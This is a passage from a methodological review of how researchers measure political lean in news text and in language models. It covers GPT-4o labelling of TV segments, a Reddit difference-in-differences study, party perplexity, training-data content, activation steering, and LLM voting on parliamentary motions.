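| Feature | Points, GPT-4o's labels | Points, adjusted to human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Republican views | +17.1 | +21.4 |
| Criticises Democratic views | +8.6 | +9.0 |
| Blames Democrats | +6.8 | +7.2 |
| Supports Democratic views | −10.4 | −11.2 |
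| Criticises Republican views | −8.2 | −10.6 |
| Blames Republicans | −9.1 | −10.6 |
| Inflammatory language | +1.2 | −3.5 (not significant) |
| Fact-based reporting | 0.0 | +2.1 (not significant) |

This equation explained 73% of the variation in the scores of segments not used to fit it. A neural network that used the full text explained 80%, so the eight features capture most of what the score measures.

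The equation can also give almost the same lean score to segments that viewers would find very different. A segment that calmly supports Republican views, with no other feature, gets 67.6, while one that criticises Democratic views, blames Democrats and uses inflammatory language gets 67.0.

Tone could still matter despite the small value for inflammatory language. The other attitudes in the list are directed at a party, but this feature counts insults against anybody. If both sides insult each other, the feature will push some scores left and others right, and its average effect will be close to zero. A version for chatbots should record whom the language targets.

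The stations also differed in whether they mostly supported their own side or criticised the other:

| Share of segments | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for own side | 69.8% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| Criticism of the other side | 61.6% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Inflammatory language | 33.6% | 18.1% | 10.5% |

("Own side" means Republican views for Fox News and Democratic views for MSNBC and CNN.)

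Fox News supported its own side more than it criticised the other, while MSNBC and CNN did the opposite. Fox was also more likely to do both in the same segment. The odds that a Fox segment supported Republican views were 12.6 times as high if it also criticised Democratic ones. The equivalent figure for MSNBC was 4.2. But MSNBC and CNN criticised more than they supported mostly during Donald Trump's first term, and on several topics they supported more than they criticised under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Fox supported more than it criticised under all three presidents.

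The comparison between stations may exaggerate how partisan Fox was relative to MSNBC, because GPT-4o missed more of the content typical of MSNBC. Three research assistants labelled 250 segments by hand. GPT-4o found 79% of the segments they marked as supporting Republican views and 75% of those they marked as criticising Democratic views, but only 62% of those supporting Democratic views and 61% of those criticising Republican views. This gap shouldn't much affect the finding about each station's balance of support and criticism, because the rates for support and criticism are similar within each pair.

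The 73% is also less surprising than it sounds, because the features came from GPT-4o's explanations of its own scores, and the same model then labelled both the features and the scores. The six attitudes towards the parties kept their direction and remained statistically significant after adjustment to human labels, which addresses part of this problem. But features such as support for Republican views make a segment more conservative almost by definition, whoever labels it.

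Before using the list on chatbots, researchers would also need to separate stance from tone. The instructions given to GPT-4o grouped criticism, mockery and negative framing of a party's ideas into one feature. An answer that politely explains why a tax cut would fail would therefore get the same mark as one that ridicules the tax cut's supporters.

### Polarisation and hostility on Reddit

The Reddit study by Wang and colleagues measured lean and tone separately. It found that after ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, but both groups became less hostile. Averaging over all users would largely cancel out the two shifts in lean, and a score that combined lean with hostility might show no change.

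The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Reddit comments might change every December regardless of AI, so the team compared two winters. For each, they calculated how comments changed after 30 November, the date of ChatGPT's release in 2022. They then subtracted the change in the winter of 2021–22 from the change in 2022–23. The difference is the estimated effect of ChatGPT, provided that comments would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both winters.

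The lean score comes from the team's list of congressional phrases and runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The hostility score is the cosine similarity between a comment's words and the word "hate".

| Measure and group | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, liberal users | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Lean, conservative users | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
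| Hostility, liberal users | −0.0002 | −0.0041 | −0.0039 |
| Hostility, conservative users | −0.0002 | −0.0045 | −0.0043 |

The lean of users' comments hardly changed in the winter when ChatGPT came out. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues describe their result as a departure from the earlier trend, not an absolute movement apart. So the result depends on whether users would have moved towards the centre again in 2022–23 without ChatGPT.

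A good reason to doubt it is that the team classified users as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to the end of November 2021, a span that includes the first half of the earlier winter period. Some users will have counted as liberal only because they happened to use a few Democratic phrases in those months. Their later comments would look more moderate even if their views never changed, an effect called regression to the mean. In 2022–23, both halves of the comparison came long after the classification, so this effect would not create a difference between them.

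The team's checks fit this explanation. When they moved the release date one year earlier, the main result reversed, with liberals apparently moving right by 0.0033 and conservatives moving left by 0.0030. They take this as evidence that Reddit was not already polarising. But the figures show almost no movement in the winter of 2020–21, so only one of the three winters shows a drift, and it is the one that overlapped with the classification. The estimated effect was about four times as large among users who comment less often. The team suggests that these users relied more on ChatGPT, but these users' labels rest on the fewest comments and so are the most likely to be wrong.

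The measurements are weak too. At least half of all comments score exactly zero, probably because comments average only 34 words and rarely contain a congressional phrase. The team compared the phrase score with seven other classifiers of political text, and none explained even 0.1% of its variation. To find comments written with AI help, they used a detector that estimates the probability that a person wrote a text. Its average estimate was only 29%, although most of the comments were written before ChatGPT was released. The team then labelled the lowest-scoring 30% as AI-assisted, which fixed the share of such comments in advance.

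The fall in hostility is more credible because it happened in the winter of ChatGPT's release, and because the team didn't select users by how hostile they were. But it is small, about 3% of a standard deviation. Tempers may also have cooled because the US midterm election campaign had ended on 8 November 2022, three weeks before the release. Comments that the detector classified as human also became less hostile. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-written comments changed how people behaved, but the end of the campaign would have the same effect.

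Both problems are fairly easy to fix. Classifying users by comments from before September 2021 would remove the overlap. Repeating the hostility analysis around the 2018 midterms, before ChatGPT was released, would show how far hostility on Reddit normally falls after an election.

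## Having the model read partisan text and vote on real motions

The methods so far score text that a model has written. Researchers can also give the model partisan text and measure its response. They can calculate how well it predicts each party's speeches, look for signs of a text's party in its internal calculations, or have it vote on motions from a real parliament. Some of these tests don't require the model to follow instructions, so they also work on base models.

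### Perplexity

Perplexity turns the probability that a model gives to a whole text into a measure of how badly the model predicts that text:

PPL(*t*) = 2^(−(1/*L*) × log₂ *P*(*t*))

Here *L* is the number of tokens in text *t*. The quantity −log₂ *P*(*t*) is a number of bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 costs three. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. The table gives invented probabilities for two short texts:

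| Text | Probability of each token | Total bits | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish estate tax | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Abolish death tax | 1/8, 1/256, 1/2 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

One unexpected word makes the perplexity four times as high.

Models divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't comparable. Dividing the bits by the number of characters instead of tokens gives 0.33 bits per character for the first text and 0.71 for the second. Characters are a poor unit across languages, since "putsch" has six letters in English but three in Czech. For translated texts, Lerner and Yvon therefore also divided the bits by the length of the English version.

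Longer texts are easier to predict per character, so Lerner and Yvon also balanced the parties' texts by length. They sorted the texts into 100 length bands and sampled from each.

### Which parties' texts the models predict best

Lerner and Yvon define a politically fair model as one that predicts every party's texts equally well. They tested the base and chat versions of five models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The texts covered 37 languages and came from the Manifesto Project, ParlaMint and 21-EuroParl, all described earlier. In most languages, the models predicted some parties' texts better than others, by more than chance would explain.

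To compare parties across countries, researchers grouped them into five families and used election programmes in ten languages. In each language, the family whose programmes the model predicted best got 4 points, and the family whose programmes it predicted worst got 0. They averaged each family's points over the languages. With a fair model, every family would average 2.0.

| Party family | Range across the ten models |
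|---|---|
| Social democrats | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservatives | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialists and other left parties | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberals | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalists and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Ranks don't show how large the differences are, but Portugal has enough text to examine them more closely. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 521 bits for a parliamentary text from the Socialist Party and 592 bits, or 14% more, for one from the far-right Chega. But it needed even more for Livre, a small green party on the left (598), and the conservative CDS (596). Chega stood out more in the election programmes, at 141 bits, compared with 113 to 127 for the other eight parties.

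The European Parliament results also don't rise or fall steadily from left to right. For the same model, the perplexity was 17.7 for the Socialists and 17.8 for the centre-right European People's Party, but 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the models favour the large traditional groups over smaller ones. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small group on the Eurosceptic right, doesn't fit this explanation, because its perplexity was only 17.9.

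The chat models tended to translate a group's speeches worse when those speeches had higher perplexity. The correlation between perplexity and translation quality ranged from −0.26 to −0.88 across models and quality measures, but each figure is based on only eight groups.

### Familiarity and agreement

Low perplexity means a text resembles what the model has learned to predict, not that the model favours its message. People can usually complete the slogan of a politician they dislike if they have heard it often enough. Unfamiliar names, local disputes and an unusual style all raise perplexity, whatever the text's politics. Large, old parties have also left more text on the web than new ones. Lerner and Yvon acknowledge that some of the test texts may have been in the models' training data, which would lower the perplexity of those texts.

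Treating predictability as support would be misleading, as an older result shows. *POLITICS* (2022) describes language models that were trained on news articles and predicted articles from the centre and right better than articles from the left. The suggested reason is that Republicans had become more alike in what they said, and uniform language is easier to predict. That explanation would hold even if the models did not lean right.

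Lerner and Yvon found that the perplexities of base models and their chat versions correlated at 0.99 across the European groups (0.97 for Gemma). They conclude that the unequal treatment of parties comes from the first stage of training and that later training hardly changes it. That is reasonable for how well the models predict each party's text, but it doesn't show that the lean in a chatbot's answers also comes from the first stage.

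There is evidence that the models' left lean comes largely from later training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put questions from a large American election survey to the base and chat versions of three models. On their scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The chat version was further left than the base version by 3.4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 2.9 for Falcon 3 and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. All three chat versions scored close to the strong Democrats.

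The researchers checked whether the base models were answering at random by repeating the questions with the two options reversed, and the models mostly gave the same answers. This rules out purely random answers, but a model that answers "support" to nearly everything would also pass. Such a model would look moderate because the survey contains both liberal and conservative proposals, so the size of the shift is less certain than its direction.

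The two studies are compatible because training a model to answer users can change which position it takes without changing how well it predicts a politician's speech. To make perplexity more informative about a model's answers, researchers could put a neutral request, such as "Write a speech about the estate tax", before each party's speech. The result would show which speech the model is more likely to write in response. Lerner and Yvon did something similar for translation by placing the original text before the translated one.

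### The political content of training data

One side's text may be more predictable because the training data contain more of it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the published training data of three open models. They sampled English documents and had two language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included anything non-political.

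| Training data | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (first stage) | OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb (first stage) | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (first stage) | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers (second stage) | OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (second stage) | OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

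The data for the second stage contain less political text, but that text is more one-sided. The classifiers may understate the imbalance, because in a test on news articles they found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The researchers also counted articles from news sites with a known political lean, without using the classifiers, and found an imbalance in the same direction.

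Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They scored the documents on each issue as the number in support minus the number opposed, divided by the total of the two. With 300 documents in support and 100 opposed, the score is 0.5. They determined the models' positions from their answers to 239 statements used in European voting quizzes, which each model answered 2,160 times in varied wordings. The correlation between data and model averaged 0.88. It was lowest for Pythia, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

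Ceron and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove that the data caused the models' positions. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues. And the first-stage datasets are so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's positions would probably match another model's training data about as well as its own. Training the same model several times, with a different political balance in the data each time, would be a much better test.

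A surplus of left-leaning text could help explain why nationalist parties come last in Lerner and Yvon's ranking. But it doesn't explain why conservatives come ahead of liberals, or why the models predict the Greens so poorly in the European Parliament. The amount of text by and about each party seems a more likely cause, but researchers can't check this because the models' developers haven't released the training data.

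### Party signals inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text, can contain political information that its answers don't reflect. Tam's classifier, described earlier, had an area under the curve of 0.945 on tweets whose party Llama 3.1 8B named correctly only 64.4% of the time. Tam trained a separate classifier for each layer. The area under the curve was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 of 32 and stayed high in later layers.

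Part of the gap between 0.945 and 64.4% arises because the first figure is an area under the curve and the second is accuracy. If a model gave every Republican tweet a 40% probability of being Republican and every Democratic tweet a 20% probability, its area under the curve would be 1, the maximum. But it would answer "Democrat" every time, and with equal numbers of tweets from each party it would be right half the time. The classifier also learned from many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples. So the gap doesn't show that the model was withholding information it had.

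Tam changed the party signal directly to test whether it affects what the model writes. The classifier's weights define a direction in the activations, with Republican tweets towards one end and Democratic tweets towards the other. Tam pushed the activations along this direction at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right, and praised the policy as fairer and more effective when pushed to the left.

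The effect extended to some questions that weren't openly political. When asked for good places to move to in the United States, the model listed Austin and Portland after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a push to the right. Its advice on cars didn't become partisan. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians, usually from the matching side.

But the control was imperfect. When steered to the right, the model still generated an argument against repealing Obamacare. Removing the party signal didn't make the text neutral either, since the model then generated text calling Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore the signal the experiment removed.

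The experiment shows that information about party is present in the activations and can change the text when researchers amplify it. It doesn't show how much the signal affects ordinary answers, because each push was 15–30% of the activations' overall size, which may be far more than a normal conversation produces. The score of 0.945 also doesn't measure which way the model leans. A politically balanced chatbot could have the same score, because information about who wrote a tweet helps predict its next word. Tam argues that models use such signals to tailor answers to the user's politics. Experiments that change what the prompt says about the user, like those of Törnberg and Schimmel, test that claim more directly.

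A single direction between two American parties is also of limited use in other countries. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using pairs of opposing statements to learn a separate direction for each of several political dimensions. This method would suit countries where a party can be left-wing on the economy and conservative on immigration.

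### Models trained on one side's text

Researchers can also train a model on one side's text and compare other models against it, much as Rozado used LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of training on partisan text. The researchers continued the training of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text, with left, centre and right collections from both news and Reddit. They then gave the resulting models the Political Compass Test, whose scales run from −10 to +10.

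Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. The largest highlighted shift came from left-leaning Reddit groups, which moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03. Training for longer or on more text didn't push the models to the extremes. These models are far too old to represent current chatbots, but because the experiment deliberately changed the training data, it is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be.

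A pair of such models could score a chatbot's answer by how well each of them predicts it:

lean = (1/*L*) × (log₂ *P*(text | right model) − log₂ *P*(text | left model))

If the left model needs 380 bits for an answer of 100 tokens and the right model needs 400, the lean is −0.2 bits per token, towards the left. An advantage over plain perplexity is that much of what makes a text hard to predict, such as rare names, cancels out because both models started as the same model. But the score still measures resemblance, and any difference in topic or style between the two sets of training text would affect it.

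Small parties may not have enough text for this approach. When Koniaris and colleagues trained models on British parliamentary speeches, 58.9% of the training data came from Conservatives and 24.3% from Labour. The models imitated these two parties fairly consistently, but their results for smaller groups varied much more from model to model.

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used partisan models to study whether ordinary ones take political positions at all. They made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B. Each version and each original model responded 105 times to each of 105 political statements. The models answered in free text, and another model rated each answer on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" or marked it as avoiding the question.

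| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% avoided | 55.0% avoided |
| Liberal | 0.4% avoided | 3.5% avoided |
| Conservative | 1.7% avoided | 12.6% avoided |

A simple average would treat avoiding a harmless question and avoiding a divisive one as equally informative. Wachter and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the properties of the questions and of whoever answers them together:

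*P*(avoids statement *i*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements, βᵢ is the value of θ at which a model avoids statement *i* half the time, and αᵢ is how sharply the statement separates cautious models from outspoken ones. If αᵢ is 1 and θ is 2 points above βᵢ, the model avoids the statement 88% of the time. A similar calculation placed the answers that took a side on a left-right scale. Both original models fell between their liberal and conservative versions.

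Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary chatbots are much less ideological than earlier studies suggested. The avoidance rates support the earlier objection to forced choices. But the labels had no category for balanced answers, so answers that set out both sides may well have counted as avoidance, even though they can still lean in their framing or tone. GPT-3.5's position on the left–right scale is also based on the roughly 820 of 11,025 answers in which it took a side, and those may not be typical of the rest.

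The partisan versions also had system prompts telling them to reflect liberal or conservative values, while the originals were told only that they were conversational assistants. The prompts alone may explain much of the difference in avoidance. Wachter and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study, and six versions of two old models are too few to calibrate a test for chatbots in general.

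### Voting in three European parliaments

Votes provide a more direct comparison of positions than wording does, because the parties and the model respond to the same proposals. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected motions from three countries:

| Country | Motions | Years | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
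| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, since the introduction often contains arguments for it. They prompted each model to vote for or against, and on the Spanish motions also allowed it to abstain. They tested eight general models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, and one model each for Norwegian and Spanish. All of these models are now old, and most are small.

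In all three countries, the models agreed most often with parties on the left and least often with those on the right. In the Netherlands, they agreed often with the Socialist Party and the GreenLeft–Labour alliance, and least with the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy. Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox were also among the parties they agreed with least. This is evidence that the left lean found in American studies isn't just a product of American politics.

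Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map of European parties. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate parties from 0 to 10 on economic policy (left to right) and social issues (libertarian to traditional). The researchers used a statistical method to relate the parties' votes to these ratings, then applied the same relationship to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, votes alone accounted for 81–97% of the variation in the ratings.

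On this map, the Dutch results look more moderate. The models score about 4 to 6 on economic policy, which Chen and colleagues call centre-left, although it is the middle of the scale. On social issues they score about 5 to 6, while several of the progressive parties they often voted with score 1 to 2. One possible reason is that the map makes inconsistent models look moderate. When a model's votes follow no party's pattern, its votes for different sides partly cancel out, which pulls its score towards the middle.

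A model's tendency to say yes could distort both results. Suppose a left-wing party supports 80 of 100 motions and a right-wing party supports 30. A model that votes for every motion agrees with the left-wing party 80% of the time and the right-wing party 30%, even if it has no political lean. Researchers should report how often such a model would agree with each party, and count only agreement beyond that. They could also reverse each motion, as with the mirrored prompts described earlier.

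Chen and colleagues tested other changes to the prompt, such as swapping "for" and "against" or replacing them with "support" and "oppose". The small models changed some of their votes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did, and the overall pattern hardly changed. The exact wording of the instruction is therefore less likely to have produced the result, but a model that agrees with most proposals would also vote consistently across these changes.

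### Party names in the motion

To measure the effect of party names, Chen and colleagues repeated the votes with a false attribution, telling the model that each motion came from a particular party. They tried every party in turn and calculated the average change:

EBI = (1/*n*) × Σ (vote with party name − vote without) × 100%

The letters stand for "Entity Bias Index", *n* is the number of motions, and a vote counts as 1 if it is in favour and 0 if it is against. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 520 of the same motions when they are attributed to Vox, the index for Vox is −8%.

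Most models became less supportive of a motion when it carried the name of a right-wing party, such as the PVV, the Progress Party or Vox. The effect was especially clear for Llama 3 8B and the two GPT models. But some models reacted to almost any party name. Mistral 7B became less supportive for nearly all the Norwegian parties, and Llama 2 7B became more supportive for many parties in all three countries. The difference between two parties' indices is therefore more informative than either index alone.

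A party's name also gives readers information about a proposal. A voter who reads that a far-right party has proposed a review of asylum rules may reasonably expect a stricter system than if a green party had proposed it. The drop in support could reflect this expectation as well as dislike of the party. Restricting the test to precise proposals, such as raising a tax from 20% to 21%, would leave less to infer. Either way, a benchmark that leaves sponsors' names in the text measures reactions to parties along with positions on policy.

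### Voting among members of Congress

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a similar test in the United States, using 1,221 floor votes from 2007 onwards and the records of 1,327 members of Congress. They told each model to act as a member of the House of Representatives and vote yes, no or abstain. They placed 42 models and all the members on one map with W-NOMINATE, a relative of DW-NOMINATE that gives each member a single fixed position.

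On the main axis, the models covered almost the whole gap between the two parties and were to the left of the typical Republican. GLM 5 Turbo and GPT 5.4 were among the most conservative, while Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 MoE were among the most liberal. In a parallel test with Supreme Court cases, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy.

On the 2022 survey questions, however, all the models were on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo became one of the most liberal of them, and Phi 3.5 MoE one of the most conservative. A ranking that reverses this way can't be measuring one stable trait. Aldahoul and colleagues accept that their scores describe how a model answers in a given role rather than a fixed ideology.

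The models' tendency to vote yes might partly explain why they appear moderate in Congress. The majority party largely decides which bills reach the floor, and each party controlled the House for part of the period. A model that supported nearly every bill would vote with Democrats in some years and Republicans in others, which would place it between them. Some extreme positions may also be unreliable. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, often changed its answers when the researchers shuffled the options.

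The models' positions also varied by issue. On the survey, about half of their positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare and immigration but strongly conservative on policing.

It isn't clear that the positions a model takes in forced votes or survey answers carry over to conversations. In an experiment by the same team, voters discussed a policy issue with a model. Voters moved towards one side when the model was instructed to argue for it, but the team found no effect when the model had no such instructions.

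### Memorised votes

A model may also recognise a bill and repeat what it has learned about the vote. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), an early version of ChatGPT compared pairs of senators by ideology, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.967 with their DW-NOMINATE scores. A model that has learned this much about Congress could predict how a typical member would vote on a well-known bill, especially when the prompt tells it to act as a member.

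*Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) distinguishes between a model having seen only the test question during training and having seen both the question and its answer. Having seen a motion may make its text easier for the model to process, but having also seen the recorded votes can change the result. A model that tends to repeat the outcome will vote with whichever side won. If it associates the bill with its sponsor, it may vote with or against the sponsor's party.

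The problem is probably worse for the American test. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that repetition on the web encourages memorisation. Thousands of pages discuss the votes on major American laws, while a routine Dutch motion may appear only on the parliament's website. Titles also make bills easier to recognise, so researchers should replace them with neutral descriptions and remove the sponsors' names.

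The best check for memorisation is to compare a model's votes on motions from before and after its training data ends. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used this design for a different task, inferring voters' ethnicity from their names. The models were about as accurate for people who registered to vote after the training data ended as for those who registered before, so they couldn't have been relying mainly on memorised voter records.

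Chen and colleagues' data allow a partial check on whether memorised votes explain GPT-3.5's lean. The model's training data end in September 2021, before any of the Dutch motions, so it can't have memorised those votes, although it may have seen similar motions from earlier years. The Norwegian motions run from 2018 to 2024. If GPT-3.5 agreed with the same parties to the same extent on motions from before and after the cutoff, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation for its lean. Since the political agenda also changes over time, researchers should match the motions by topic before comparing the two periods.

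## Testing whether the score measures political lean

A score from any of the methods described so far is useful only if it tracks political lean in the kind of text researchers want to score. Most studies test a score on more text from the source used to build it, such as speeches by other members of the same legislature, which is an easy test. Language models write differently from legislators, so a more informative test uses a different kind of text whose political lean people have judged.

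### From Congress to television

Dutta and colleagues ran such a test in the appendix to *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*. They built a score much like Gentzkow and Shapiro's from congressional speeches and applied it to television.

1. They used the chi-square statistic to find the most partisan bigrams in Congress, leaving out any that appeared fewer than 20 times in their television transcripts. They kept 1,000.
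2. They trained a regression to predict legislators' DW-NOMINATE scores from how often each legislator used those bigrams. For legislators outside the training data, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.849.
3. Three trained research assistants rated 250 television segments, each about 800 words long, from −5 (strongly liberal) to +5 (strongly conservative). The team averaged the three ratings.
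4. They applied the regression to the same segments. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.225.

A correlation of 0.225 means the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. With 250 segments, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.34. On a second set of segments, which people had labelled liberal, neutral or conservative for an earlier study, the correlation was 0.119.

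Two other methods did much better on the segments that the assistants rated:

| Method | Segments | Correlation with ratings | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score built on Congress | 250 | 0.225 | Does this sound like a liberal or a conservative legislator? |
| Word-choice model | 224, cable only | 0.819 | How easily can an observer tell this from broadcast news? |
| AI judge (GPT-4o) | 250 | 0.92 | How liberal or conservative is this text? |

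The figures aren't a fair ranking of the methods because the questions differ. GPT-4o had an advantage because it was instructed to make nearly the same judgement as the research assistants. The word-choice model uses Gentzkow and colleagues' definition of partisanship to compare a segment from Fox News, MSNBC or CNN with news from ABC, CBS and NBC. This model was trained on television, so its result suggests that counting words can work when the reference text is the same kind of text as the text being scored.

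The 0.819 correlation is hard to interpret because the appendix doesn't explain how the team turned a comparison with broadcast news into a left–right score. Fox News and MSNBC can both be easy to tell from broadcast news, so that comparison alone doesn't show whether a segment leans left or right. If the team used the station to decide the direction, part of the correlation comes from knowing which segments were from Fox.

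The choice of segments probably raised all three correlations. Dutta and colleagues picked segments that covered the whole range of GPT-4o's scores, although much television news is close to neutral, and clear cases are easier to rank. The classifier that Boxell and colleagues trained correlated at only 0.29 with human ratings of news articles, but it put more than 70% of the articles that readers found clearly partisan in the correct half.

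The fall from 0.849 to 0.225 also combines a change of genre with a change of text length. In Congress, each data point was a legislator's whole collection of speeches, while on television it was 800 words, which may contain only a few of the 1,000 bigrams. Separating the two effects would have required scoring 800-word pieces of congressional speech as well. Both the shorter text and the change of genre are also problems when scoring a single chatbot answer.

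### Single texts and averages

The television result can be reconciled with Rozado's correlation of 0.80 between phrase scores and ratings of news outlets. An outlet's score averages thousands of articles, and averaging cancels errors that differ from one article to the next.

Suppose a text's score is the sum of its source's real lean, an error that all the source's texts share, and an error particular to that text. If the real lean has a variance of 1 across sources, the shared error a variance of *S* and the individual error a variance of *N*, the average score of *k* texts correlates with the real lean at:

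*r* = 1 / √(1 + *S* + *N*/*k*)

The table sets *N* so that a single text gives the television figure of 0.225:

| Texts averaged | No shared error (*S* = 0) | Shared error as large as the real differences (*S* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Averaging a score over a thousand texts can rank sources nearly perfectly, even if the score is almost useless for one text, as long as the texts don't share errors. Shared errors keep the correlation from rising above 0.71, however many texts researchers collect. Wang and colleagues rely on averaging when they argue that random mistakes in spotting AI-written comments are unlikely to create a pattern across millions of comments. Their argument doesn't hold for consistent mistakes, such as a tendency to flag formal writing.

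Scoring errors are especially likely to be shared across a chatbot's answers, because a model writes all its answers in much the same style and may repeat a stock phrase that happens to be on one party's list.

Averaging helps in real data, but it has limits. Dutta and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate GPT-4o's scores, and the correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.896 for single segments to 0.976 for whole programmes. But Gentzkow and Shapiro found a correlation of only 0.40 between their index and outside ratings of newspapers, even though they compared only papers that had used the listed phrases at least 25,000 times in a year.

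Those ratings came from users of Mondo Times, a website that lists news media. The reported significance level implies a sample of about 40 papers, so the true correlation could be roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Gentzkow and Shapiro also point out that most papers had only a few ratings, and that users judged opinion pages as well as news, while the index covers only news. A low correlation can therefore result from flaws in the ratings as well as from a poor score.

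The correlation also depends on how much the sources differ. Rozado's outlets ranged from left to right, while ordinary daily newspapers are probably more alike. If the sources in the first column of the table were only a quarter as far apart, with the same errors, the correlation for 100 texts would fall from 0.92 to 0.50. Leading chatbots probably differ less than news outlets do, so a test on outlets is likely to overstate how well a score can rank chatbots.

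Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, found a similar problem in research on Twitter. Published accuracies for guessing users' politics were nearly 30% higher than researchers could expect for ordinary users, because of how researchers had collected the users in their test sets.

### Classifiers that fail outside their own corpus

*The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text* (Yan, Lavoie and Das, 2017) tested how well classifiers transfer between three American collections, each with a liberal and a conservative half. The collections were the Congressional Record for 2005 to 2014, articles from the left-leaning news site Salon and the right-leaning Townhall, and text from two online encyclopedias, the liberal RationalWiki and the conservative Conservapedia.

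They trained a bigram classifier on each collection and tested it on all three, always using text from the same year. The figures are areas under the curve, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing:

| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on news sites | Tested on encyclopedias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| News sites | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Encyclopedias | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

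Each classifier did well on the collection it was trained on and poorly on the others. Transfer was best from Congress to the news sites, perhaps because phrases spread from Congress to the sites. New phrases typically appeared in the Congressional Record about two days before the sites used them.

A technique for adapting classifiers to new kinds of text raised the 0.67 only to 0.69. Yan and colleagues also tried adding congressional speeches to the news classifier's training data. This never improved the results, and it made them worse once the training data included at least a tenth of the labelled news articles. They conclude that the difference between a Democrat and a Republican in Congress isn't the same as the difference between Salon and Townhall. That is probably right, but with only one site on each side, the classifier may have learned the sites' house styles. Boxell and colleagues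 found a much smaller loss when they tested on unfamiliar outlets, so a classifier trained on many outlets may transfer better than this table suggests.

Yan and colleagues also used the three classifiers to rank 500 Wikipedia administrators by the political text they had added. The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.01. The administrator whom the congressional classifier ranked as most liberal came 282nd on the second list and 487th on the third. Wikipedia requires neutral writing, so the text may have had little political lean to measure. But a researcher using only one classifier would not have seen that the rankings disagreed.

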